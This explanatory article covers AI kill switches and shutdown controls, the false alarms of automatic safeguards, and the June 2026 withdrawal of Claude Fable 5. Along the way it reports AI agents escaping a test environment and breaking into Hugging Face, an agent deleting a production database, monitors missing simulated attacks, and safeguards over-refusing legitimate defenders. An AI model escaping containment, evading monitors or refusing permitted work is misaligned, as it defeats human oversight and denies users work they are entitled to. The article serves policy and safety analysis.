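# Kill switches and shutdown mechanisms for AI systems, and their effect on legitimate users

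## What does it mean to shut down an AI system?

A shutdown mechanism, which journalists and legislators usually call a kill switch, is any control that halts an AI system or part of it, whether a person or a program triggers it. The name comes from machinery, where a bystander can use the emergency stop on a factory machine to shut it off as fast as possible, even if that damages the machine. AI systems have several controls rather than a single button, and different parties operate them to stop different things.

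Suppose a firm uses an AI agent (an AI system that acts through tools and accounts as well as producing text) to chase unpaid invoices, and the agent starts sending reminders to customers who have already paid. The user, the employee who set the task, can press a stop button that ends her session. The firm is the operator, which put the system to work and is responsible for its use. Its IT department can withdraw the agent's logins to the mailbox and the accounting software. The developer, the company that trained the model and serves it over the internet, can suspend the firm's account, which also stops every other agent the firm runs on that account. Any of these actions would probably end the reminders. But the stop button doesn't affect a second copy that runs on a schedule every night, and the developer may not learn of the problem for days.

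The timing of a shutdown also matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that stopping the source of harmful outputs after they have taken effect may prevent further damage but leaves the earlier damage in place. Lieu, a California congressman who sponsors shutdown legislation, describes an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database.

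### The model, the program and the system

An agent has at least two parts. The model takes in text and puts out text. A separate program, which engineers call the harness, does the rest, in a loop:

1. The program sends the model the task and a list of available tools.
2. The model returns output, which may be an answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to send an email to a given address.
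3. The program reads the request and, if its rules allow, carries it out with the credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) that the operator supplied.
4. The program sends the result back to the model, and the loop starts again.

In an email agent, the model has no direct access to the mailbox. A program sends emails at the model's request, so no email goes out if the program stops running, blocks the request or no longer has valid credentials. This is true whether the model outputs an agreement to stop, an argument against stopping or a request for one more email. Output saying that the agent has stopped is also not evidence that the program has stopped.

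*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how societies halt running machinery, favours external layers of control that do not depend on the agent's cooperation. Commercial products already work this way. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce business, that blocks the credentials an agent needs. The company says the block holds even against an agent that tries to evade it, but this is only a vendor's claim. The principle is sound as long as the agent cannot tamper with the controls. An agent is harder to stop if it has permission to rewrite its own harness or start another one elsewhere.

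Halting the model often doesn't halt the harness, the program that sends it requests. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compares the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script. If one developer cuts off its model, the harness can send the same request to another developer's model. Nguyen adds that a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can sit anywhere online, so only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That may be right for a harness nobody can find, but the invoice agent's harness runs on a server the firm pays for, so the firm can shut it down there.

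The system is broader still, and Perez counts tools, sensors, credentials, cloud infrastructure and human users among its parts. Sienicki and Sienicki treat autonomy as a property of this whole deployment, because the surrounding software supplies the tools, the memory and the chance to keep working with less supervision. An agent can also hand parts of its task to other agents, so stopping it may require stopping each of them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a private-law framework for controlling agents in which each sub-agent's credential derives from the first agent's, so revoking the first invalidates the rest. This stops only actions that require one of the revoked credentials, though for a business agent that covers most of what could go wrong.

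### Where a halt acts, and who holds the control

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, gives the most systematic account of the options. It sorts shutdown controls into levels, from the chips and buildings an AI system runs on to the software through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with the technical power to carry out a shutdown, who may or may not be the developer. Shutdowns at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, an owner might block one network address or many, or disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

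Both the developer and the operator have controls at the **account** level. MuleSoft's product lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account. How much else stops depends on the operator's setup. Security specialists in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* advise giving every agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it. If an agent instead runs under an employee's login, revoking that login also locks out the employee.

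The **interface** is the connection through which the operator's program reaches the model, usually an API (a channel for software to call other software). The developer or a cloud company that resells the model can restrict it. The operator can also route its agents' calls through its own gateway, where staff can inspect the traffic or cut it off. Closing the gateway stops that operator's agents, but if the developer closes the connection, every product that relies on it stops.

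Only the party that serves the **model** can stop serving it, and for most commercial models that is the developer or its cloud partner. According to Alex Goryachev, a technology commentator, a company running agents on somebody else's model has the authority to shut down only its own integration. Stopping the model affects every customer at once. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that workflows built on a model could break overnight. Another executive in the same article says smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on one set of models.

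A firm can block traffic on its own **network**, and a hosting company or internet provider can block it further out. Blocking an address also disconnects anyone else behind it. The target of an attack can act too, and in one case it was better placed to stop the activity than the AI system's developer, operator or user. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test got out of their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI needed four more days to trace it to its own agents.

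At the **chip** level, the owner of the hardware can disconnect it, which also stops anything else running on it. Several proposals would give an outside authority some of that power. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested in 2024 that advanced chips should need a valid operating licence to run. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, describes a variant in which each chip waits for a message from the authorities every minute and stops if none arrives. A fault in the signal would therefore have the same effect as an order to stop, and would interrupt legitimate work.

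The operator of a **data centre** can cut its power or its network connection. This is the least selective of the six options because it cuts off service to every customer in the building.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the readiness of the measures needed for a halt, including those at the lower two levels. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction. The paper concerns a halt coordinated by governments, a much larger undertaking than stopping one firm's agent, but its list of requirements carries over. The authorities must first know where the chips are. Tracking shipments and inspecting data centres present no technical obstacle, but gathering the chips into a small number of registered data centres would take significant effort.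 Someone must then decide which centres need oversight and install controls there, such as switches on the chips, limits on the connections between them, or outside measurements that reveal what kind of work they are doing. Barnett and colleagues rate controls at the data-centre level as technically ready, but they rate the readiness of controls inside the chip as low, the grade for measures without even functional prototypes.

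Axios, by contrast, reports that versions of the chip-licensing technology already exist but would need to be made harder to bypass. The two assessments may be closer than they look, since a feature that works for a cooperative owner may be far from able to withstand a hostile one. Barnett and colleagues also call their grades preliminary, and hardware makers have done more work since then. IT Brew mentions Sentry, a September 2026 Nvidia product that is meant to monitor and quarantine agents at the hardware level.

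With so many controls available, choosing one is itself difficult. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, the person giving the order has to find out where the incident originates, which measure will end it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. If a criminal is using a commercial model, restricting API access may be enough. If an agent has escaped its environment without the operator noticing, the response may require several broader measures at once and cooperation among owners who have never worked together.

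### Hosted models and copies elsewhere

Most of these controls assume a hosted model, one that runs on servers the developer owns or rents. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but that doing the same globally is almost impossible. Even a hosted model may not have a single cable to unplug. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) notes that large AI systems span many data centres, with backup equipment that protects workloads in an outage. This equipment is meant to keep the service running for customers, so anyone trying to shut the system down has to deal with it.

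A developer's account, interface and model controls do not work on copies of a model that run on other people's machines. Such copies can exist because the developer published the model's weights or because someone stole them. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. These copies can then be stopped only through the network, the chip or the building, which belong to whoever owns the machine. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown fairly straightforward for a system confined to data centres, but doubt that it is feasible at all for one that has spread across personal computers. For that case, they suggest investigating measures such as switching off parts of the electricity grid, which would cut off far more people than the AI system's users. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops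 and office networks, and that nobody can shut all of it down without first finding all of it.

A hospital that runs a copy of an AI system on its own server does not have to worry that the developer will withdraw it remotely. The developer's lack of remote control makes unauthorized copies hard to stop, but it also protects legitimate users.

### From throttling to shutdown

"Shutting down" covers acts of very different severity. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill still in committee in September, lists examples.

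| Kind of halt | What changes | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | The system runs more slowly, or with less computing power or access | Everything, at reduced speed or volume |
| Disabling a capability | The system no longer performs one kind of task | All other tasks |
| Revoking access | A user, organisation or agent loses permission | Nothing, though others carry on |
| Suspending | The account or service stops for a time | The prospect of resuming |
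| Shutting down | The system stops for everyone | Nothing, unless a backup exists |

The bill also mentions moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, which lessens the disruption from any of the other measures. It does not define suspension or distinguish it from shutdown, so the table follows ordinary usage.

In practice, these kinds of shutdown overlap. Throttling can amount to a shutdown for someone whose work is urgent, and disabling a capability most affects the people with a good reason to use it. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, filters diverted requests touching cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Most customers would have noticed little, but a security engineer trying to repair a vulnerability had a worse tool. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations,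 from soft stops, which shrink its permissions or its access to tools. A soft stop would leave the invoice agent able to read the accounts but unable to send mail, which seems enough for most office mishaps. For a system that controls something physical, choosing the right kind of stop is not enough, because a sudden stop can do harm unless the machinery first reaches a safe state, in which neither it nor anything that depends on it does further damage.

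### Who or what sets it off

A manual trigger requires a human decision. An automatic trigger is a rule or detector that starts the halt by itself. Nitzberg's chip, which stops when a message fails to arrive, is purely automatic.

OpenAI's current shutdown procedure is partly automated. Axios reports that after the Hugging Face incident, the company set an AI monitor to read its agents' chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it acts. When the monitor alerts staff, they have 30 minutes to identify a false alarm. People still make the decision, but if they remain in doubt after that time, they must pause the activity. OpenAI says it aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe cases. It also claims, in hindsight, that the present monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

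Automatic triggers can fire on legitimate activity or fail to fire while harm is under way. Because serious misuse is rare, even an accurate detector may produce many false alarms. Anthropic's report on the risks of its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test of the company's monitoring on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. According to Axios, half of the attacks escaped detection in every trial, and only eight were caught in every trial. The testers designed the attacks for the test, so the figures do not give a detection rate for everyday misuse, but they do suggest that an operator should not rely on an automatic trigger alone.

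### The dual-use problem

A control that stops a dangerous system can also stop a harmless one, and it works the same way no matter who uses it. This dual-use problem takes the form of three failures.

Shutting down an AI system can cut off users who are entitled to use it. Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from that model and from Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted related model. The company could not sort its users by nationality, Perez writes, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Global access to Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

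The wrong person can also use a shutdown mechanism. Perez gives the example of the red button beside an escalator, which anyone can press without cause, and the sudden stop can injure riders. With AI, the worry extends to governments. Castro (2024) argued in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* that switches built into chips would make users at home and abroad fear that the U.S. government could unilaterally shut down their computing. He was objecting to proposals, not to anything a government had done, but a foreign hospital or bank deciding whose chips to buy would still have reason to ask about the risk.

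The third failure is the reverse, in which the person who needs to stop the system cannot. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, about 80% involved no stop. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring mostly involved somebody who had the practical means to intervene but no clear legal authority to use them. In cases involving vehicles, robots and agents, the missing element was mostly technical means. The 80% includes cases in which no stop was possible, so it does not measure how often people tried to stop a system and could not. A database of harms also probably under-records systems that somebody stopped in time.

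Reducing one of these failures tends to increase another. If everyone can reach the button, as on the escalator, fewer people who need it will lack it, but more people will press it without cause. Restricting it to a few officials has the opposite effect. Narrow controls ease the conflict because a firm loses only one task when an agent's credentials are wrongly revoked, while every customer loses the service when a model is wrongly withdrawn. But somebody has to build the narrow control beforehand, and in June 2026 nobody had done so.

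## Why do automatic shutdowns catch legitimate users?

Serious misuse is so rare that an automatic trigger can stop more legitimate users than harmful ones. Better detectors reduce the problem but can't remove it, partly because legitimate and harmful users sometimes do the same thing.

### From behaviour to a halt

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two ways to detect a break-in. Signature detection looks for behaviour that matches a list of known bad behaviour. Anomaly detection compares behaviour with a record of what is normal for a user or machine and flags anything unusual. It can therefore catch an attack that nobody has described before, but it can also flag a legitimate user whose work that day is unusual.

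Take the agent that chases unpaid invoices. Suppose it sends 40 emails on an average day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the daily number usually varies) of 10. A very simple detector would compute

score = (emails sent today − 40) / 10

and suspend the agent's credentials once the score passes a threshold of 4, which happens at the 81st email. At the end of the quarter the agent has 90 reminders to send, so it stops before it has finished, on the day the firm needs it most. With a threshold of 6 it would have completed the work, but somebody who hijacked it could also have sent 100 emails before anything stopped them. Real detectors combine many measurements, such as the tools an agent calls, the hour and the amount of data leaving the firm. They still end by comparing a score with a threshold.

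Many AI safeguards use scores from a classifier, a smaller model trained on labelled examples to recognise harmful text. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier with public weights that gives each prompt a verdict, a policy category and a confidence score for that category. An application can then automatically block a prompt classified as cyber-abuse with high confidence, and send one classified as regulated advice with lower confidence to a larger classifier or a human.

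Signature lists produce false alarms too. Over seven days in June 2026, the security company Sophos recorded which actions by AI coding agents its antivirus software blocked on Windows machines. According to CNews' *ИИ-помощники программистов заставляют срабатывать антивирусы* (2026), a Russian report on the findings, access to stored credentials made up 56.2% of the blocked activity. The agents were decrypting saved browser passwords for routine work, such as operating a browser for their users, but password thieves do this too. In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the Python installer from its official site with a built-in Windows tool. The antivirus blocked that attempt and a second one with a different built-in tool, because attackers use both tools. The figures come from one vendor and cover only blocked activity, so they show what triggers the antivirus but not how often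 its alarms are false.

### Why most alarms are false

In this invented example, a service handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones, and every flag halts the session.

- Harmful sessions halted: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Legitimate sessions halted: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of halts that are right: 99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

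The general formula is Bayes' theorem, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(harm | alarm) = P(harm) × P(alarm | harm) / [P(harm) × P(alarm | harm) + P(no harm) × P(alarm | no harm)]

P(harm) is the base rate, here one session in 10,000. The base-rate fallacy is to ignore this rate and conclude from "99% detection, 0.1% false alarms" that a session that triggers an alarm is almost certainly harmful. Catching all 100 harmful sessions would leave the share of correct halts at about 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to about half.

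At a rate of one wrongful halt per 1,000 sessions, a user with 5,000 typical sessions a year can expect five wrongful halts a year, while someone with 50 can expect one every 20 years. The people who rely on the service most are therefore wrongly halted most often, and a developer that surveys its average customer may never hear about it.

Axelsson did the same calculation for a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. More than two decades later, Erbacher (2022) complained in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that it was still unclear how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be. The Hacker News'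 *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that 94.1% of AI-related security alerts between February and June 2026 were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. These figures come from the trade press and cover alerts rather than shutdowns, but they are close to those in the invented example.

One remedy is to have a person check each alarm before anything stops, as OpenAI's staff do within their 30 minutes. Axelsson doubted that this would last, arguing from studies of power stations and other industrial plants that operators would stop trusting an alarm long before half of its warnings were false.

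A recent experiment on a related task supports his view. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who approved a coding agent's commands one by one, until the experimenters replaced a single prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, with the share falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so developers with something to lose may well do better. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain unless people stopped reading the prompts. It is also the best argument for automatic triggers, since a classifier does not become less attentive as a session goes on.

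### Where to put the threshold

Suppose the probability that a session is harmful is p. A false alarm costs C_F and a missed alarm costs C_M. Halting does damage only if the session is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. Letting the session run does damage only if it is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_M. Halting is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_F < p × C_M

which rearranges to

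p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The shutdown threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm.

Developers and users bear different costs, so they can want different thresholds without either being mistaken. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a wrongful halt costs the developer €10 in support time and goodwill, while a missed case of misuse costs it €990. Its threshold is 10 / 1,000, or 1%. An alarm that is right 9% of the time is well above that, so the developer halts the session. The user loses €300 from a wrongful halt, because she misses a deadline, and €100 if somebody has hijacked her agent and the session continues. Her threshold is 300 / 400, or 75%, so she would let the session run.

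Adding the developer's and the user's costs together gives a threshold of 310 / 1,400, about 22%, which favours the user. But serious misuse mostly hurts people who are neither the developer nor the user. If a missed alarm also costs these third parties €10,000, the threshold drops to under 3% and the halt is justified. Harm to third parties can therefore justify a low threshold, but a developer finds one attractive for a different reason, which is that somebody else pays for most of the false alarms. Conventional security accounting also overlooks costs to users. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) counts the cost of a detector as its operating cost plus the damage from missed intrusions, so it includes a wrongly blocked user only to the extent that she costs the operator something.

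Because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, even though it expected many false positives. When C_M is that large, the threshold is close to zero, so a question exceeds it just by being about biology. Anthropic diverted the blocked queries to a weaker model, which lowered C_F, though not to zero.

C_F is also lower for the developer if users don't notice the halt. Fable 5 at first had hidden safeguards to prevent people from using it to develop rival frontier models. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong trade-off and would make the safeguards visible. Users can't report a false alarm if they don't know a safeguard was triggered, so hiding safeguards also deprives the developer of the evidence it needs to set the threshold well.

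This assumes that p is a real probability, but a classifier's confidence score often isn't. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes a control layer for agents, reports that a classifier labelled ordinary actions such as writing a file or sending an email as attacks with a confidence of 1.00. The classifier had been trained on malicious prompts rather than agents' actions. A developer who used that score as p would have halted all of those actions at any threshold.

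### Voting among detectors

Using several detectors can reduce false alarms. Suppose there are three, each with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one on a session doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong. The table applies three voting rules to the same invented million sessions.

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Legitimate sessions halted per day | Harmful sessions stopped, of 100 |
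|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may halt | 2.97% | 0.0125% | About 29,700 | Nearly 100 |
| Two must agree | 0.03% | 0.73% | About 300 | 99 |
| All three must agree | 0.0001% | 14.3% | 1 | 86 |

Suppose three detectors monitor each session and make independent errors, each flagging 1% of legitimate sessions and missing 5% of harmful ones. If any one detector can halt a session, about 3% of legitimate sessions are halted (1 − 0.99³) and 0.0125% of harmful ones are missed (0.05³). If all three must flag a session to halt it, false alarms fall to 0.0001% (0.01³), but misses rise to about 14% (1 − 0.95³). Requiring two of the three gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.03% (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³) and a miss rate of about 0.7% (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³), both lower than a single detector's.

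The gain depends on the detectors making independent errors. If all three err on exactly the same sessions, every rule gives 1% false alarms and 5% misses, and the extra two detectors add nothing. Partial overlap also raises the false-alarm rate. If some feature, such as the name of a toxic chemical, makes all three fire on 0.5% of legitimate sessions, requiring two to agree still leaves a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, about 17 times the rate in the table. Detectors built on the same model or trained on the same data are likely to share such weaknesses.

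*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared safeguards that Anthropic uses against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Two were separate models that read the conversation, and a third, a probe, was a small calculation on the protected model's own internal activity. The two separate models' scores were more alike than the scores of the probe and the larger separate model. Combining the probe with a separate model also stopped more attacks than combining the two separate models. These comparisons used attack attempts, so they are evidence about whether safeguards miss the same attacks. Whether their false alarms overlap in the same way is an open question.

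Anthropic's coding agent uses a version of the rule that all must agree. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that errs towards blocking, followed by a slower check of whatever the filter flags. An action is blocked only if both stages flag it. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower check cut the first rate to 0.4% but raised the second to 17%. Both rates moved in the direction the table predicts, even though the two stages run the same model on nearly the same prompt and so are far from independent.

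Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested the opposite rule, in which any reviewer may veto a request. They gave AI reviewers 1,215 requests, of which 767 were lawful. The best single reviewer, Qwen3.5-27B, wrongly approved one forbidden request. Adding a second reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, removed that error but blocked another 171 lawful requests. When Qwen3.5-27B was instead added to a weaker model, it removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and blocked only eight more lawful requests. An extra veto is worth having when the existing reviewer wrongly approves many requests and the new one rarely makes mistakes.

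### The same request from different people

A security researcher and an attacker may send a model the same request to look for weaknesses in a server. A detector that reads only the text will give both requests the same score, so no threshold can separate them. If 95 of every 100 people who send that request are defending their own systems, the developer can stop all 100 or none. More training doesn't help, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell defenders from attackers.

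Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, analysed 2,390 real exchanges from a US collegiate competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a false alarm. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, but it reached 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before anyone exploits them). Requests for log analysis, which use little attack vocabulary, were never refused. Words such as "exploit" and "payload" made a refusal 2.72 times as likely, even when the students stated that they were defenders. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) reports that Russian state hackers have taken advantage of this sensitivity to wording by planting alarming text in malware to stop AI tools from analysing it.

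A model may disregard a student's statement that she is a defender because an attacker can type the same sentence. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that current safeguards infer the context of a request from the request itself, which the user wrote, so the context is easy to fake. He concludes that however strict developers make these safeguards, they will continue to refuse some legitimate users and help some harmful ones.

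### Checking the user's authorisation

Wybitul proposes using context that the user can't easily forge. The developer would define risk categories, such as advanced virology. A classifier would assign each output to a category, and the system would check whether the user holds the credentials for it. Most content would need no credentials, but high-risk content would need proof of affiliation with an institution, which a third party would confirm through an organisational email address and an authorised representative. If the user lacked a credential, the refusal would name it. A verified user would get the answer, and the system would record this in an audit log. The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from all users.

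The scheme works by lowering the base rate of harmful sessions among verified users. If only one verified session in a million were harmful, about 0.1% of the alarms on verified users would be correct, instead of 9%, for the detector in the invented example. Because 0.1% is well below the developer's 1% threshold, the developer could let those sessions run. This reasoning fails if attackers steal credentials or obtain them legitimately, and the scheme does not help unverified users.

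Wybitul concedes that users would face a loss of privacy, unequal access and friction from false positives. The privacy loss is fairly concrete, since a verified researcher's most sensitive questions are logged under her name. The people excluded would be those with no institution to vouch for them, such as freelancers, hobbyists who maintain widely used software, and researchers in countries whose universities a foreign verifier doesn't recognise.

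 The paper is a proposal and reports no trial, so how many people would fall outside the scheme is unknown.

In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes how Claude Code found a security flaw in his own product and a safeguard then stopped it from making the one-line repair. He could apply for an exemption, but he says that meant sending an identity document, waiting several business days and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. This is one angry user's account, but his complaint is hard to dismiss because the flaw stays open while he waits, and criminals can use models without safeguards.

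Looking up a credential is easier than deciding whether a permission covers a particular action. Jing and colleagues tested this by keeping the action fixed and changing only the evidence. For example, a refund is permitted while an employee's delegation is active but not after her manager revokes it. Two of eight guardrail configurations judged all 160 written cases correctly, but one of them, GPT-OSS Safeguard, wrongly denied 174 of 767 permitted requests on a larger set of formal access policies. In one case, it missed an indirect grant of permission and refused a fictional employee access to an expense claim she had submitted herself. Anthropic found a related weakness in its coding agent's classifier. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered it.

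Detectors make more errors when evidence is limited. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) tests a detector for unauthorised requests to web applications. The detector caught every unauthorised request in the benchmark but also flagged 33.65% of the authorised ones. The researchers attribute these false alarms to insufficient evidence of authorisation.

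### Measured false-alarm rates

Published rates from 2025 and 2026 range from zero to more than a third, and differences in test design explain much of the spread. Besides the studies above, the table draws on three other sources. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an earlier generation of Anthropic's safeguards on chemistry questions from two academic benchmarks. *BioFirewall* (2026) had three Claude models screen a mixture of harmless and toxin sequences. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of the coding agent's classifier on tasks that deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, but it deserves less weight because it is a secondhand account.

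| Source | Legitimate activity in the test | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | A month of live queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 0.05% at most |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | General chemistry questions; graduate-level ones | 1.5%; 26% |
| Anthropic | 10,000 actions from its own staff's coding sessions | 0.4% |
| BestHub | 111 permitted actions in ambiguous tasks | 19.8% |
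| *Parallax* | 50 routine developer actions, default setting; strictest setting | 0%; 36% |
| *BioFirewall* | Harmless biological sequences, by model | 0%; 6.6%; 37.6% |

The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged, including any real misuse. The classifiers ran in the background during the test, without affecting users. Almost all traffic is presumably legitimate, so the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than 0.05%. An earlier version had flagged 0.38%. But an average over all users is of little use to a chemist, whose questions resemble the graduate-level set. *Constitutional Classifiers* found that larger classifiers produced fewer false alarms on chemistry at the same level of protection, so developers can fix part of the problem by making classifiers more capable. The average for Fable 5 calls for similar caution. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback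 Is Live* cites early Anthropic data in which safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions on average, including correct interventions as well as false alarms. When Anthropic restored the model with a new classifier, it acknowledged that routine coding and debugging would set off more false alarms than before.

*Parallax* tested its default and strictest settings on the same 50 actions. The strictest setting wrongly blocked 18 of them, and 14 of those blocks came from the classifier with the unsuitable training data. The default setting wrongly blocked none, but with only 50 actions, its true rate of wrongful blocks could still be as high as about 6%.

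*BioFirewall* shows why a false-alarm rate means little without the matching miss rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a false-alarm rate of 0%, but it also refused none of the toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 6.6%. Opus 4.8 did better for most purposes because it raised far fewer false alarms while missing only slightly more toxins.

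Test design matters just as much for the coding agent's classifier, which missed 17% of dangerous actions in Anthropic's test and 81% in the stress test. Anthropic's sample contained ordinary work plus 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, while the stress test consisted of hard cases. An operator whose agents do routine work can expect a false-alarm rate closer to Anthropic's. The 17% miss rate is less certain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

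A rate per action also understates how likely a user is to encounter a false alarm during a long session. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, if the errors are independent). Anthropic says that ending the session each time would be a serious problem for long tasks. Instead, its system tells the agent that the action was refused, and the agent looks for another way to proceed. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the system hands control to the user, or ends the process if nobody is there to take over.

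Some halts result from technical faults rather than suspicion. In one of Jing and colleagues' set-ups, a small model had to return its decision in a structured format, but in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases it returned nothing the surrounding program could use. The program blocked the action each time, as a cautious design should, but anyone counting blocked actions would have credited the guardrail with stopping them. Forcing the output into a fixed format made every decision usable, though the repaired guardrail still refused some lawful requests, including a few that a simpler set-up had approved.

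## What has happened when users lost access?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and withdrew both from every customer that Friday. The two products share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

### The order of 12 June and the return

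According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

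Bove (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government was concerned that hostile actors could get past the safeguards and misuse the models. Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. In a post on 30 June, Anthropic traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers. By then it had run its own tests and found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could produce the same results.

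The government and Anthropic may have been answering different questions. If a safeguard is supposed to hold, any way around it is a failure, and a government worried that the next failure will be more serious has a reason to act. Anthropic was asking whether this failure gave anyone an ability they couldn't get elsewhere. Both could be right on the facts and still disagree about the order. Anthropic also argued that the government's standard, applied across the industry, would essentially halt all new releases, since no developer can yet make a model immune to such techniques.

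Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in defending its product. Perez notes that the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic reports that testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the original and the revised safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the order is harder to explain, though the government may have had information it didn't disclose.

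Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since proposed scoring such weaknesses on four criteria: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they need, and how easily someone could find them. By Anthropic's own account, the June finding would score low on at least the first two. With an agreed scale, both sides could have argued about how serious a weakness was rather than only whether it existed, but they would still have had no agreed score that justifies a recall.

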